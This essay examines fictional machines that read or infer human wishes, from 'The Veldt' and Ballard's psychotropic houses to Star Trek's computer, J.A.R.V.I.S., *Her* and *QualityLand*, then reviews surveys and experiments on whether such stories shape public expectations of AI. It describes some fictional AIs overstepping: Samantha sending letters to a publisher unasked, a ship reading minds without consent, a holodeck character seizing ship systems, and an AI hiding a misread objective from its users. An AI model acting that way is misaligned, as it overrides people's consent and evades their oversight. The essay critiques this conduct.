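In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), a family lives in a house that cooks, cleans and rocks them to sleep. Its nursery picks up "telepathic emanations" from the children (quoted in LitCharts' *The Veldt*) and surrounds them with the sights, sounds and smells of whatever they imagine. The ten-year-old twins, Peter and Wendy, used to imagine fairy tales, but now the walls always show a hot African grassland where lions are feeding. Their father, George, goes in and thinks hard about Aladdin and his lamp, but nothing changes. *Analysis of Ray Bradbury's The Veldt* (2022) notes that by this point only the children can control the walls. When George decides to shut the house down, the twins lock their parents in the nursery, where the lions kill them.

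Critics have mostly read this as a story about families. Tearle (2022), in *A Summary and Analysis of Ray Bradbury’s ‘The Veldt’*, reads it as a warning about technology coming between parents and children. Interesting Literature's *Bradbury’s ‘The Veldt’* (2023) interprets the lions as the twins' resentment brought to life. It also observes that the grassland, which is only supposed to feel real, becomes real. At that point the nursery stops depicting a wish and starts carrying it out.

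Bradbury's psychologist explains that therapists originally used such nurseries to study the patterns a child's mind left on the walls, in order to help the child. That use needs the same mind-reading, but differs in what happens afterwards. The difference matters because angry children can imagine dreadful things happening to their parents without wanting them to happen, and a room that couldn't tell what a child imagined from what the child wanted would endanger any family.

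The twins are a harder case, because by the end they do have a plan, which is to lure their parents into the nursery and lock the door. Reading the twins' minds more accurately would only have confirmed what they wanted. George wants to live, and presumably the nursery could have read that too, but by then it gives his thoughts no weight. Knowing exactly what everyone in a house wants doesn't settle what to do when those wants conflict. The same problem comes up in ordinary disagreements, such as when a guest wants a warm bedroom and her host wants a small gas bill. Gabriel preferred values to individual wishes partly in response to this problem.

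The Professor in *Stalker* carries a bomb to the Room in his rucksack because he is afraid of what other visitors, including would-be dictators, might want. In the end he takes the bomb apart.

### Moods that outlast the person

In J. G. Ballard's "The Thousand Dreams of Stellavista" (1962), "psychotropic" houses change their shape, size and texture in response to their owners. Groppo's dissertation on Ballard (2009) describes them as sensitive to moods and unconscious wishes. According to Spuybroek's essay on architecture, *Matter and image* (2023), the walls contain "sensocells" that work much like today's proximity sensors. They record where the occupants are and how they move, and from this the house gradually builds a map of their moods and character. This is more modest than telepathy, and of all the mind-readers discussed here, it is the easiest to imagine someone building. In a passage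 quoted in the blog post *Vermillion Sands* (2011), Ballard's narrator explains that the first models echoed every shift of mood, so that living in one was "like inhabiting someone else's brain".

The houses also keep what they record. This can be an attraction, because the laughter of a happy family might do the next owners good. But when the narrator, a lawyer named Howard Talbot, views one house, the ceiling still rises and falls with an earlier owner's breathing, with a spasm that seems to come from a failing heart. He and his wife settle on a house that once belonged to Gloria Tremayne, a film star who shot her husband and whom Talbot had helped defend at her trial. She is dead, but the house still behaves as if she lived there. Talbot grows fascinated with her, his wife leaves him, and he begins to act like the murdered husband. One night the room he is in convulses and nearly kills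 him.

A mood is evidence of how someone feels at the time. The house treats it as a standing instruction, so whatever Tremayne felt in her worst months becomes a permanent feature of the building. The same mistake could happen with a single occupant and no murder. Suppose the guest in the cold room shivers through one feverish night. The heating system correctly detects that she wants more heat, but then keeps her bedroom at 26 degrees for the rest of her stay, when she no longer wants it.

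Talbot believes that the attack was the house replaying its memory of the killing, and that his wife would have ended up in Tremayne's role if she had stayed. Groppo thinks Talbot supplies much of the drama himself. Talbot sees a wall swell, decides that it is one of Tremayne's moods, and plays his part accordingly. That makes it hard to explain a bed lifting off the floor, though Talbot is the only witness. Both accounts could be true, which would be worse than either alone. If Talbot reacts to the walls and the walls record his reactions, the house is helping to produce the moods it measures.

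Spuybroek thinks the house's memory of Tremayne is a smaller problem than its failure to absorb enough of Talbot. But he doesn't want a house that fits its owner perfectly, either. He contrasts Ballard's house with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which he says does what people want so well that it does it instead of them. He also asks who is really in charge when a butler brings the whisky a second before his master orders it. He would like a house that records people's habits and returns them slightly altered, after some delay. That is vague as a design, but the delay would help especially with passing moods, since many are gone by the next morning.

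### Thoughts and permission

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe an interstellar society in which highly capable AIs, called Minds, run the ships and artificial worlds. The Minds could read human thoughts, but they consider it a serious wrong. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* does it anyway. It looks for people who have taken part in atrocities, searches their memories for proof, and makes one old man experience what the victims of a genocide went through. The other ships shun it and have given it an obscene nickname.

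They object that the *Grey Area* looked into the old man's mind without permission. By all appearances it reads him accurately, and many readers will feel that he deserves what he gets. This objection doesn't depend on anything that goes wrong in the other stories, because it would apply equally to a machine that read people perfectly and then treated them well, or read them and did nothing.

"Liar!" has traces of the same objection. Early in the story, Ashe describes walking beside Herbie and realizing that he hadn't said anything aloud. "Sure, I thought lots, but that isn't the same thing, is it?" he says. Calvin remarks that people are used to thinking of their thoughts as private. Before Herbie has told her a single lie, she is ashamed that it knows about her feelings for Ashe. When she asks whether it has told anyone, it says no, because nobody has asked, which gives her little protection.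 Bogert soon taunts Lanning with a secret that he believes came from Lanning's mind.

Ashe's remark also suggests a problem besides privacy: a machine that acts directly on thoughts takes away people's chance to decide whether to ask for something. Many wishes never become requests because the person reconsiders or forgets them. Morbius, for example, would have sincerely said no if someone had asked whether he wanted the ship's officers torn to pieces.

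Asking first wouldn't prevent every failure. The twins would have said yes, but it was their parents who needed to agree. In "Liar!", Herbie offers to tell Calvin what Ashe thinks of her, and she says she doesn't want to know. Herbie answers that it thinks she would want to, and it is right. A mind-reader can always claim that some deeper part of a person has agreed, and if that counts as consent, nobody can refuse. So a rule of consent works only if what people say takes precedence over what the machine reads in their minds, even when it reads them correctly.

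Such a rule can leave people without help that they badly need but can't bring themselves to ask for. A machine that notices the need could still raise the subject and let the person answer, as a tactful host might ask a shivering guest whether she is feeling well.

Real consent can also go badly. Talbot knows what psychotropic houses do when he moves into one. Groppo argues that Talbot wants the house's influence because he is dissatisfied with his own life, and at the end he expects to switch it on again. *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013) recounts a starker case from Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010). A man agrees to let a Mind occupy his body for a year. He makes the same mistake as the father in "The Monkey's Paw" and sets no other conditions, and the Mind abuses his body for its own amusement. Some of the other Minds find this distasteful but accept it because he agreed.

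The taboo on reading minds protects people only if the Minds observe it. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* observes that a Mind monitors all of its inhabitants to make sure they are content. They can tell it to stop listening to their conversations, and it appears to do so, at least for a while, but they presumably can't check. It is also unclear how much privacy the taboo preserves, since a Mind that watches someone all day without looking into her brain could still work out much of what she is thinking, as Ballard's house did with motion sensors.

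## Why do machine assistants in films and novels so often simply understand?

Many fictional machines can't read minds but still do what people mean. Like a human listener, they work from the words, the situation, and some knowledge of the speaker. The ship's computer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) is probably the best-known example. When Captain Picard wants a drink, he says "Tea. Earl Grey. Hot." to a machine in the wall, and a cup of tea appears.

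### How the crew of the *Enterprise* talk to their computer

Benett Axtell and Cosmin Munteanu, two researchers in Toronto, treated the series as a record of how people imagine an ideal talking computer. In *Tea, Earl Grey, Hot* (2021), they compared the crew's exchanges with the computer to how people used voice assistants at the time. They chose a long series over a film because it includes dull requests as well as exciting ones.

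According to the University of Toronto's *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, Axtell read 69,355 lines of dialogue in transcripts and found 1,372 exchanges between characters and the ship's computers, including those that run the lifts, the replicators (which make food and drink) and the holodeck (a room that simulates places and people). She sorted the exchanges into seven categories: commands, questions, statements, passwords, "wake-up" words that get the computer's attention, comments, and conversation. Stevens notes in *Comparing Voice User Interfaces* that the dataset also records the episode, the speaker and the computer's response.

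About 95% of the exchanges were brief and functional, and the remaining 70 or so were more like conversations. People in the lift, for example, say "Deck Five" without a please or a thank you. The exchanges also depended heavily on context and combined speech with other ways of communicating, and the computer often acted without speaking.

None of the seven categories covers misunderstandings or questions the computer asks back, and neither the paper's abstract nor the university's article gives a rate for either. The dataset is public, and TidyTuesday (2021), a weekly data-analysis exercise, offers a copy, so anyone could count them.

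Axtell found that the *Enterprise* crew and users of Amazon's Alexa wanted much the same things, including entertainment and small household jobs such as making tea or changing the temperature. The *Enterprise* computer could also do heavy analysis, such as scanning an alien life form, which Alexa couldn't. But Axtell and Munteanu thought the important differences were in design and had little to do with computing power. Companies were trying to make Alexa and Google Home as conversational as possible, while the *Enterprise* crew hardly converses with its computer. People now hold long conversations with chatbots, so the comparison's description of real assistants is out of date.

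These results suggest that the ship's computer's task is easier than it seems. In a lift, "Deck Five" can hardly be anything but a destination. Picard orders his tea as if he were filling in a form, giving the item, then the variety, then the temperature. The crew seldom require as much inference as the guest who remarked that it was cold, whose listener had to work out that she was making a request at all.

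When Captain Picard orders tea in Star Trek, he never says how strong he wants it or that it should come in a cup, so the machine has to work that out. In the description of a talk for IxDA, the Interaction Design Association, the technology consultant Dan Hon asks designers whether they have ever thought about how the captain gets his tea. He also warns them against borrowing wholesale from fiction, which he thinks rarely deals with unintended consequences.

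Real voice assistants fail in many ways that the computer on the *Enterprise* rarely does. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 voice assistant failures from users and sorted them by 12 sources of failure. The collection shows how many separate things have to go right before a spoken request produces the right result, though it can't show how often assistants fail.

### An opponent for Data

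One exception is "Elementary, Dear Data", an episode from 1988. Data, an android officer on the ship, is playing Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck with the engineer Geordi La Forge. The game is no fun, because Data has memorized every Holmes story and solves the case at once. The ship's doctor, Pulaski, bets that he couldn't solve a mystery whose ending he didn't know.

Data asks the computer for a new mystery in the Holmes style. According to a fan-written summary on Fandom, the computer merely recombines pieces of the old stories, and Data recognizes them. La Forge then asks for an adversary "capable of defeating Data". The computer creates a version of Holmes's enemy, Professor Moriarty, who realizes he is in a simulation, has Pulaski kidnapped, and takes control of some of the ship's systems.

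In TrekCore's synopsis, the characters conclude that the computer created an opponent to match Data's intelligence when it should have matched Holmes's. That would make La Forge's mistake a single wrong name. But naming Data was sensible, because Data had found the games too easy. La Forge didn't specify that the opponent should have no access to the ship's controls. He wanted an opponent for a game, and a character could be clever enough to beat Data at detection without that access. A human friend organizing the game would have assumed this limit without discussion.

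The computer does give La Forge a chance to say so. It asks him to define the parameters of the program, and Pulaski sees this as a chance to limit the risk, but La Forge tells the computer to do whatever is necessary. The question didn't help because neither of them could imagine what the risk was. Asking whether the opponent should have access to the ship would have been more useful, but it would have resolved the plot early in the episode.

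### A butler and a girlfriend

In *Iron Man* (2008), an assistant called J.A.R.V.I.S. runs the inventor Tony Stark's house and flying armour. Stark talks to it in jokes and half-sentences. When it shows him a gold design for the armour, he finds it ostentatious and asks for some hot-rod red. J.A.R.V.I.S. replies that this should help him keep a low profile, and adds the red. To make that joke, it has to understand that red won't make the armour less showy and that Stark wants it anyway.

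J.A.R.V.I.S. also asks questions when it needs to. When Stark starts a secret project, it asks whether to store the files on his company's database, and he tells it to use his private server. On his first long flight, it warns him that ice is building up on the armour. He keeps climbing until the armour freezes, then falls most of the way back before it restarts. Williamson's over-zealous humanoids would have turned him round, but J.A.R.V.I.S. understands what Stark wants, tells him what is wrong with it, and lets him decide.

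Samantha, in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), acts more on her own initiative. She is an operating system with a woman's voice, and her owner, Theodore, is a lonely man who writes personal letters for other people. The installation program asks him about his relationship with his mother and cuts off his answer. After that, Samantha learns about him by talking to him and reading his files. She goes through thousands of old emails in a moment and tells him that about 86 are worth keeping.

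Later, Samantha picks out the best of Theodore's letters and sends them to a publisher without asking him. The publisher wants to turn them into a book, and Theodore is delighted. He had probably hoped for something like this but would never have tried it himself, so she has inferred a wish he hadn't voiced. The film treats this as a gift, but it could have gone badly. The publisher might have said no, and some of Theodore's customers might not want letters about their private lives published. A human friend who did the same thing would be overstepping, even if it turned out well.

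*Her* then shows that a machine can understand a person without continuing to serve him. Samantha tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, and that she is in love with 641 of them. Soon after, she and the other operating systems leave. Nothing suggests she has stopped understanding him. She knows he wants her to stay, and she is kind about it, but she has come to want other things.

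### Help that arrives before anyone asks

In Ken Liu's short story "The Perfect Match" (2012), Tilly, an assistant owned by a company called Centillion, wakes a man named Sai with music, plans his day and finds him a date. Sai is content until his neighbour Jenny, who goes to great trouble to avoid Centillion's devices, persuades him that Tilly is shaping his wishes as well as serving them. He and Jenny try to sabotage the company, which catches them and offers them jobs.

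Sai has no easy way to find out whether Jenny is right. If Tilly suggests a restaurant and he enjoys it, his record will show that Tilly predicted his taste correctly. The record would look the same if he would have enjoyed a dozen other places just as much and went to this one because Tilly suggested it. Ballard's house affected its owner's moods in a similar way, but the company that owns Tilly also has a commercial reason to prefer some restaurants to others.

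In Marc-Uwe Kling's comic novel *QualityLand* (2017), an online retailer called TheShop sends people goods they haven't ordered, because its system predicts that they want them. A scrap-metal worker named Peter Jobless receives a pink vibrator in the shape of a dolphin. He doesn't want it and tries to return it. TheShop refuses, claiming that its system knows what he wants and doesn't make mistakes.

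A wrong parcel is a trivial error if the customer can return it. TheShop makes it a serious one by treating Peter's profile as better evidence of what he wants than his own word, so nothing he says can show that the profile is wrong. Samantha never faces this problem because the film's writer wrote Theodore to be pleased.

In the television series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), most of humanity listens through earpieces to an AI that gives people errands and quests that make them feel useful. A nun named Simone wants to shut it down, and it agrees to let her if she finds the Holy Grail. The last episode reveals that a programmer originally wrote it as an app for a chain of chicken-wing restaurants. Her code described customer satisfaction as the company's holy grail, and the AI took the phrase literally.

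It's a silly joke with a fair point in it. An AI that deals smoothly with billions of people, and presumably understands thousands of their figures of speech every second, has built its largest project on one it misread at the start. Its users have no reason to suspect this, because every conversation they have with it goes well and they can't see the objective its maker gave it.

### Why writers make understanding easy

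Viewers know what Picard wants as soon as he asks for it. If the replicator asked whether he wanted milk in his tea, they would have to watch it learn something they mostly didn't care about. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Make It So* (2022) describes *The Next Generation* as a set of "character moments, risk taking, and ethical conundrums" held together by soothing technical chatter, and questions about milk would delay all of these. Writers therefore tend to show a machine misunderstanding someone only when the misunderstanding matters to the plot or gets a laugh. *Iron Man* includes J.A.R.V.I.S.'s question about where to store the files because Stark's answer shows that he no longer trusts his own company.

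Machines that simply understand are also easy to write, because the same person usually writes both the request and the response. The automatic doors in *Star Trek* are a simple example. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?*, the designer Christopher Noessel points out that the doors gauge people's intentions before opening, which is more sophisticated than it first seems. He adds that they work perfectly in the story, although they didn't on set. In the original series, the doors seemed to detect who meant to walk through because stagehands, who already knew, pulled them open on cue. Similarly, the ship's computer seems to understand a request because the scriptwriter already knows what the character means.

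The machine's role in the story also matters. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, says in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that an AI must be able to communicate with the other characters to suit a story. She thinks this reinforces people's existing tendency to take communication as a sign of intelligence. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, names relationships as one of the main themes of films about AI, and audiences judge relationships by human standards. In the Marvel comics, Jarvis was Stark's human butler. The film-makers turned him into software but kept his tact, his dry remarks and his knowledge of his employer's habits.

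Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who writes about science fiction, has made the most developed argument of this kind. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, she argues that film-makers often use AI to tell stories about people. The AI can stand for a fear, a longing, an oppressed group or a stage in a character's growth, and film-makers sacrifice technical accuracy when it gets in the way of the drama. She points out that human actors play the robots, and doubts that *Ex Machina* (2014), about a robot woman who escapes from her maker, would still work if a real robot took the part. She also quotes the director Willi Kubica, who calls a learning AI "the perfect thing to have for a story" because a character should learn something on its journey.

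Hermann (2024) gives the example of *Brave New World* in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*. In Aldous Huxley's novel, human beings run the totalitarian world government, while in the 2020 television version an AI called Indra runs it. If a writer can swap people for an AI and keep the story's point about unaccountable power, that point isn't specifically about AI. Hermann mostly discusses menacing machines and says little about obliging ones, but Stark's butler is the same sort of swap.

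Hermann concludes that such films are a poor guide to real technology. An AI needs abilities that look magical to serve the drama, and she cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says the limits of anything magical are hard to know. This applies closely to J.A.R.V.I.S., because the film never shows it failing to interpret a request, so viewers can't tell the limits of its understanding.

Hermann also complains that fiction gives AI a will of its own and so hides the people who design it and decide how to use it. Her *Terminator won't save us* (2018), written for the German internet research institute HIIG, gives predictive policing in the United States as a real problem that killer robots distract from. The records such systems learn from carry past injustices into their predictions. The complaint fits *Her* well, since the company that sells Samantha hardly appears in the film, but it doesn't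 fit "The Perfect Match" or *QualityLand*, which are mostly about a company and why it wants to know people's wishes.

Her main argument seems right. Writers make machines understand people because a scene needs it, and that tells us almost nothing about what engineers can build. But it doesn't show that the picture is false. Chatbots now respond to casual, joking requests with an ease that looked fanciful in 2008, when *Iron Man* came out. The film's writers hadn't forecast that, and had only needed somebody for Stark to talk to while he was alone in his workshop.

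### Designers who want to build what they saw

A poor forecast can still influence what people build. ADTmag's trade article *Men are from Earth computers are from Vulcan* (2001) named the computers on *Star Trek* as the ideal for voice systems, and mentioned the Earl Grey tea. Google Design's *Design Is [Helpful]* introduces a talk by Nandini Stocker, who worked on conversation design at Google. The introduction names *Star Trek*'s computer, J.A.R.V.I.S. and Samantha as what science fiction promises, says reality "has a lot of catching up to do", and asks what is slowing designers down. Stocker answers that voice interfaces should follow the rules of communication between people, which is close to Grice's view of conversation.

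Other makers have said similar things in public. In January 2016, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, announced that he would build an AI to run his home and compared it to Jarvis in *Iron Man*. By December he had a working version, which he called Jarvis. One difficulty he described was that when he asked it to turn up the air conditioning in "my office", he meant a different room from the one his wife meant by the same words. The film's J.A.R.V.I.S. mostly serves one man, so its writers never had to deal with this. In 2017 Amazon let owners of its Echo speakers address them as "Computer", as the crew of the *Enterprise* do. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI presented a new voice for ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her".

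These statements are weaker evidence of fiction's influence than they seem. A company might make all its design decisions on other grounds, then mention a famous film because it helps explain the product to customers. The wake word is a real design choice that follows the fiction, but a small one. Axtell and Munteanu's comparison even counts somewhat against a strong influence. If designers had copied *The Next Generation* closely, the assistants of 2021 would have talked less, relied more on context, and often done the job in silence. Designers seem to have adopted the series' goal of a computer that people can talk to, but not the way its computer behaves.

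Fiction may, however, have shaped chatbots' personalities. Singler says that people who talk to chatbots are meeting personas "designed in the light of those existing AI stories, even trained on them", so she isn't surprised that chatbots seem to fulfil the expectations those stories created. If she is right, a chatbot's resemblance to Samantha comes partly from its designers, so it is weak evidence that the films foresaw anything. She doesn't blame science fiction for this, and says that people are by nature both storytellers and audiences.

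Hermann (2020) doesn't deny that stories have this kind of effect. *Beware of fictional AI narratives* notes that commentators count science fiction among the narratives that shape AI research, public acceptance and political decisions. Her view that the films are really about people is compatible with designers' habit of using them as models. The two together are more worrying than either alone, because a designer who copies J.A.R.V.I.S. is copying a character written to make Tony Stark more interesting.

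Some researchers want to make better use of fiction's influence. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* reports that a growing number of AI experts want new fiction to help people imagine futures in which algorithms do no great harm. Noessel's related idea was to compare the lessons of existing films with the concerns of AI experts, then ask writers for the missing stories. He wanted to stop short of propaganda, which could be difficult. A story commissioned to show an assistant checking what its user meant would still have to make that interesting to an audience.

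Designers also choose which parts of a story to take. TechRadar's article suggests that people who build technology too often chase the promise in science fiction and ignore its warnings. Altman's post could be an example, although a single word is weak evidence. In *Her*, a voice understands a lonely man almost at once, but he later learns that it is also in love with 641 others.

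## Do stories change what people expect of AI?

Someone who has watched J.A.R.V.I.S. understand Tony Stark's jokes may expect a real assistant to understand her own. Many writers on AI take this influence for granted, but it is hard to demonstrate. A researcher would need to show that, after a story about a machine that understands people, audiences expect more understanding from real machines than they would have without the story.

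Few studies can show whether stories change what people expect of AI. Some describe the stories without surveying the audience. Many survey people about what they watch and what they believe, and find that the two are correlated. The films may have changed the beliefs, but people who already expect a lot of AI, or already dread it, may also be more likely to choose films about it. An interest in technology could also lead people to both the films and the beliefs. An experiment can separate these possibilities if researchers randomly assign what people watch, because then the groups differ beforehand only by chance.

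### What audiences are offered

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* is the best-known account of what stories about AI contain. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge after four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. They concluded that stories in the English-speaking West usually give intelligent machines human bodies and show extreme outcomes, with AI either ending disease and poverty or enslaving everyone. One workshop speaker had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

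The experts paired each major hope about AI with a fear. For example, they paired the hope that machines will gratify people's desires, from entertainment to companionship, with the fear that people will lose interest in one another. In *Her*, both partly come true for Theodore. Portrayals also vary between countries. The Royal Society's press release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat, and says that Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends or tools.

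The Royal Society also warned that stories can create "false expectations and perceptions that are hard to overturn". That may well be true, but it was the judgement of experts at workshops that didn't measure what audiences believed before or after a film.

For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with seven members of Japan's association of science fiction writers (six critics and one writer) to pick 115 fictional AI systems. They described each system by nine characteristics and used statistical methods to group similar systems into four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. They then placed these types on a map with axes for intelligence and humanity.

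This shows that fiction offers more than killer robots. However, diversity was one of the criteria for choosing the 115 systems, so the variety is partly a result of the selection. The list also doesn't measure how often people encounter each type, since an obscure novel counts as much as *The Terminator*. And a machine's place on the map doesn't show whether it understands what people want, because a very intelligent, very human-like machine could still take an order literally, as Asimov's lost robot did.

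### Surveys of viewers

Pintér's Hungarian-language review, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), covers English-language research on science fiction, AI and robots published up to 2025. It includes several surveys that compare what people watch with how they feel.

Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015. People who said they watched more science fiction films and television were also more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The relationship was moderate and remained after Liang and Lee accounted for demographic differences. But people who are already nervous about technology may choose to watch more science fiction, and adjusting for demographics doesn't rule that out.

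In 2013, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. According to Pintér, people who consumed more science fiction were more likely to oppose such weapons, especially if they had just been thinking about science fiction. Viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more opposed than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. Perhaps viewers learned different lessons from what they watched, but the two audiences may also have already differed in temperament and politics.

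In a later American survey by Paul Brewer and colleagues, watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether someone supported AI. Science fiction fans who followed technology news supported AI more, while fans who regularly talked about technology with other people supported it less. Results like these underlie Pintér's main conclusion that fiction's effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. For example, the same film may reassure a reader of technology magazines and alarm someone whose friends are worried about their jobs. But these are correlations too, and people who are already worried may be the ones who start the conversations.

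None of this is about whether people believe machines understand them, either. A person can hold that belief and still fear the machine. She might be afraid of a robot like Herbie because it knows what she is thinking.

Two other studies come a little closer to measuring what people expect AI to do. Karim Nader and colleagues held focus groups and ran an online survey in the United States. Asked to describe AI in one word, 11% of participants named or alluded to a fictional AI such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Many thought AI could replace human workers but couldn't feel emotions. Participants judged *Black Mirror*, a series of mostly bleak stories about technology, to be the most realistic portrayal, with 56.9% choosing that description. Pintér takes this as a sign that science fiction shapes how Americans see AI. It could also mean people call a story realistic when it matches what they already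 think.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative sample of the British public what they thought AI was and how they felt about eight common hopes and fears. The four hopes were very long life, freedom from work, the fulfilment of desires, and power over others. According to Pintér's summary of the results, only long life and freedom from work made people more excited than anxious. The fulfilment of desires, which is what an obliging assistant promises, did not. The summary gives no reason, and respondents may have been worried about loneliness rather than wishes that go wrong.

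### Where films turn up in conversation

Interviews show what people use films for, though they establish causes no better than surveys do. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. (Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review.) The researchers interviewed half the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

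Interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad long-term future with AI and robots, and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. The separation matters because someone may be able to describe a robot uprising in detail without expecting one.

Students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and humans with nothing left to do. About a third used films as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Students' descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. The most common theme was ease, such as robots that cook and clean, or a house where "you could just tell things to turn on or off". Few students mentioned a film that had helped them picture a good future, and the only titles they named were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*.

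Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They argue that it comes from a lack of stories about good futures with AI rather than unwillingness to imagine them. The lack of stories probably contributes, but trouble is also easier to narrate than contentment, whatever films a person has seen. One of the students made a similar point about drama. Everyone in the sample had grown up with the same films, so the interviews can't show how well people would describe a bad future if they hadn't.

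Vicsek and Pinter don't list misunderstood requests among their themes. The bad machines the students described sought power or made people useless, and the good ones did the housework. Nobody quoted in the paper worried that a machine that cooked and cleaned might misunderstand what they wanted. Perhaps the students assumed, as scriptwriters do, that a helpful machine knows what would help, or perhaps the problem seemed too small to mention when they had been asked to describe a catastrophe.

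Films influenced what the students could picture more than what they expected. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six thought it completely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated something true. They often saw the dramatic scenarios as possible but not urgent, because they placed them 100 to 200 years away. A few students reacted against the gloomy portrayals and became more positive about AI.

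Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected may still draw on it. That is plausible, but people can also mention a film to explain an idea they didn't get from it. A student who fears losing control over her life to computers might mention *The Matrix* because she knows the interviewer has seen it. One student said he was influenced by *Terminator* even though he had never seen it. If he is right, asking people which films they have watched will miss some of fiction's influence.

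An older British study supports the idea that people often use films to illustrate a view they already hold. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about technologies such as genetically modified crops and stem cells. Pintér reports that participants mentioned science fiction often, but frequently did so jokingly or ironically, and used it more as a metaphor than as a source of facts. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for the public's worries lets them avoid answering those worries. Her point also applies to optimistic expectations, since a company whose assistant disappoints customers might blame films instead of its own advertisements.

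People mention films much less when asked about technology than when asked about the future. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including some who mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

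The difference between Nader's 11% and Pew's 8% doesn't show that fiction is losing its influence, because the questions were different and Pew had never asked this one before. The 8% also doesn't measure how much fiction shapes expectations. A person can name the Terminator without expecting AI to behave like it, or name ChatGPT and still expect it to behave like Samantha.

### Experiments

Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Afterwards, 77.3% said that mechanization would fundamentally transform the world by 2030, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But this is weak evidence that the films shaped their views. Pintér points out that we don't know what the students thought beforehand. The study also had no comparison group that watched something else, and engineering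 students might well have given the same answers without the films.

Young and Carpenter varied how their survey worded and introduced its questions about weapons. Pintér reports that neither the framing of the issue nor the first impression people received had a significant effect. In contrast, James Bingaman and colleagues presented AI to Americans either as social progress or as a Pandora's box, using text and pictures that included images from films, and found that the presentation changed how far people supported AI or wanted to ban it. Pintér concludes that films could fundamentally affect whether the public accepts AI. That goes too far, because seeing a film still with a message chosen by researchers is different from watching a film.

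The best recent causal evidence concerns beliefs about the machine itself. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied mind attribution, people's judgements about whether something has mental capacities such as intentions, memory or feelings. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to four groups. The participants knew little about AI, although 86% had used ChatGPT at least a few times.

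Three of the groups watched a video of less than five minutes about language models, and the fourth watched no video. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how language models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools, listed uses for them and gave tips on wording requests. The third presented them as companions. These approaches come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing by its mechanism, by its purpose, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the intentional stance.

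Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups by how the ratings clustered. They put "having intentions" in the emotional group, along with having free will and being self-aware.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
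| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, including having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| How human-like language models are (a separate question) | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. For the cognitive ratings, the 95% confidence intervals were 4.85 to 5.14 for people who saw the companion video and 4.39 to 4.56 for everyone else, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is still modest. Even participants who were told that language models are like close friends gave them low ratings for the group of capacities that includes intentions. The 2.15 is an average for that whole group, not for intentions alone.

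Understanding is harder to judge from these results. One of the 40 items was "understanding how others are feeling", which is different from understanding what someone wants done. The companion video also repeatedly described language models as understanding people, saying that they show empathy, adapt to a user's preferences and may ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous. Participants who then rated understanding highly might have been convinced, or might have been repeating the video. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the five capacities that the video mentioned, and the effect persisted, but participants could still have guessed what kind of answer the researchers wanted. The companion video also drew the language model as a robot figure, while the other two drew it as a labelled box, so the picture may have contributed to the effect.

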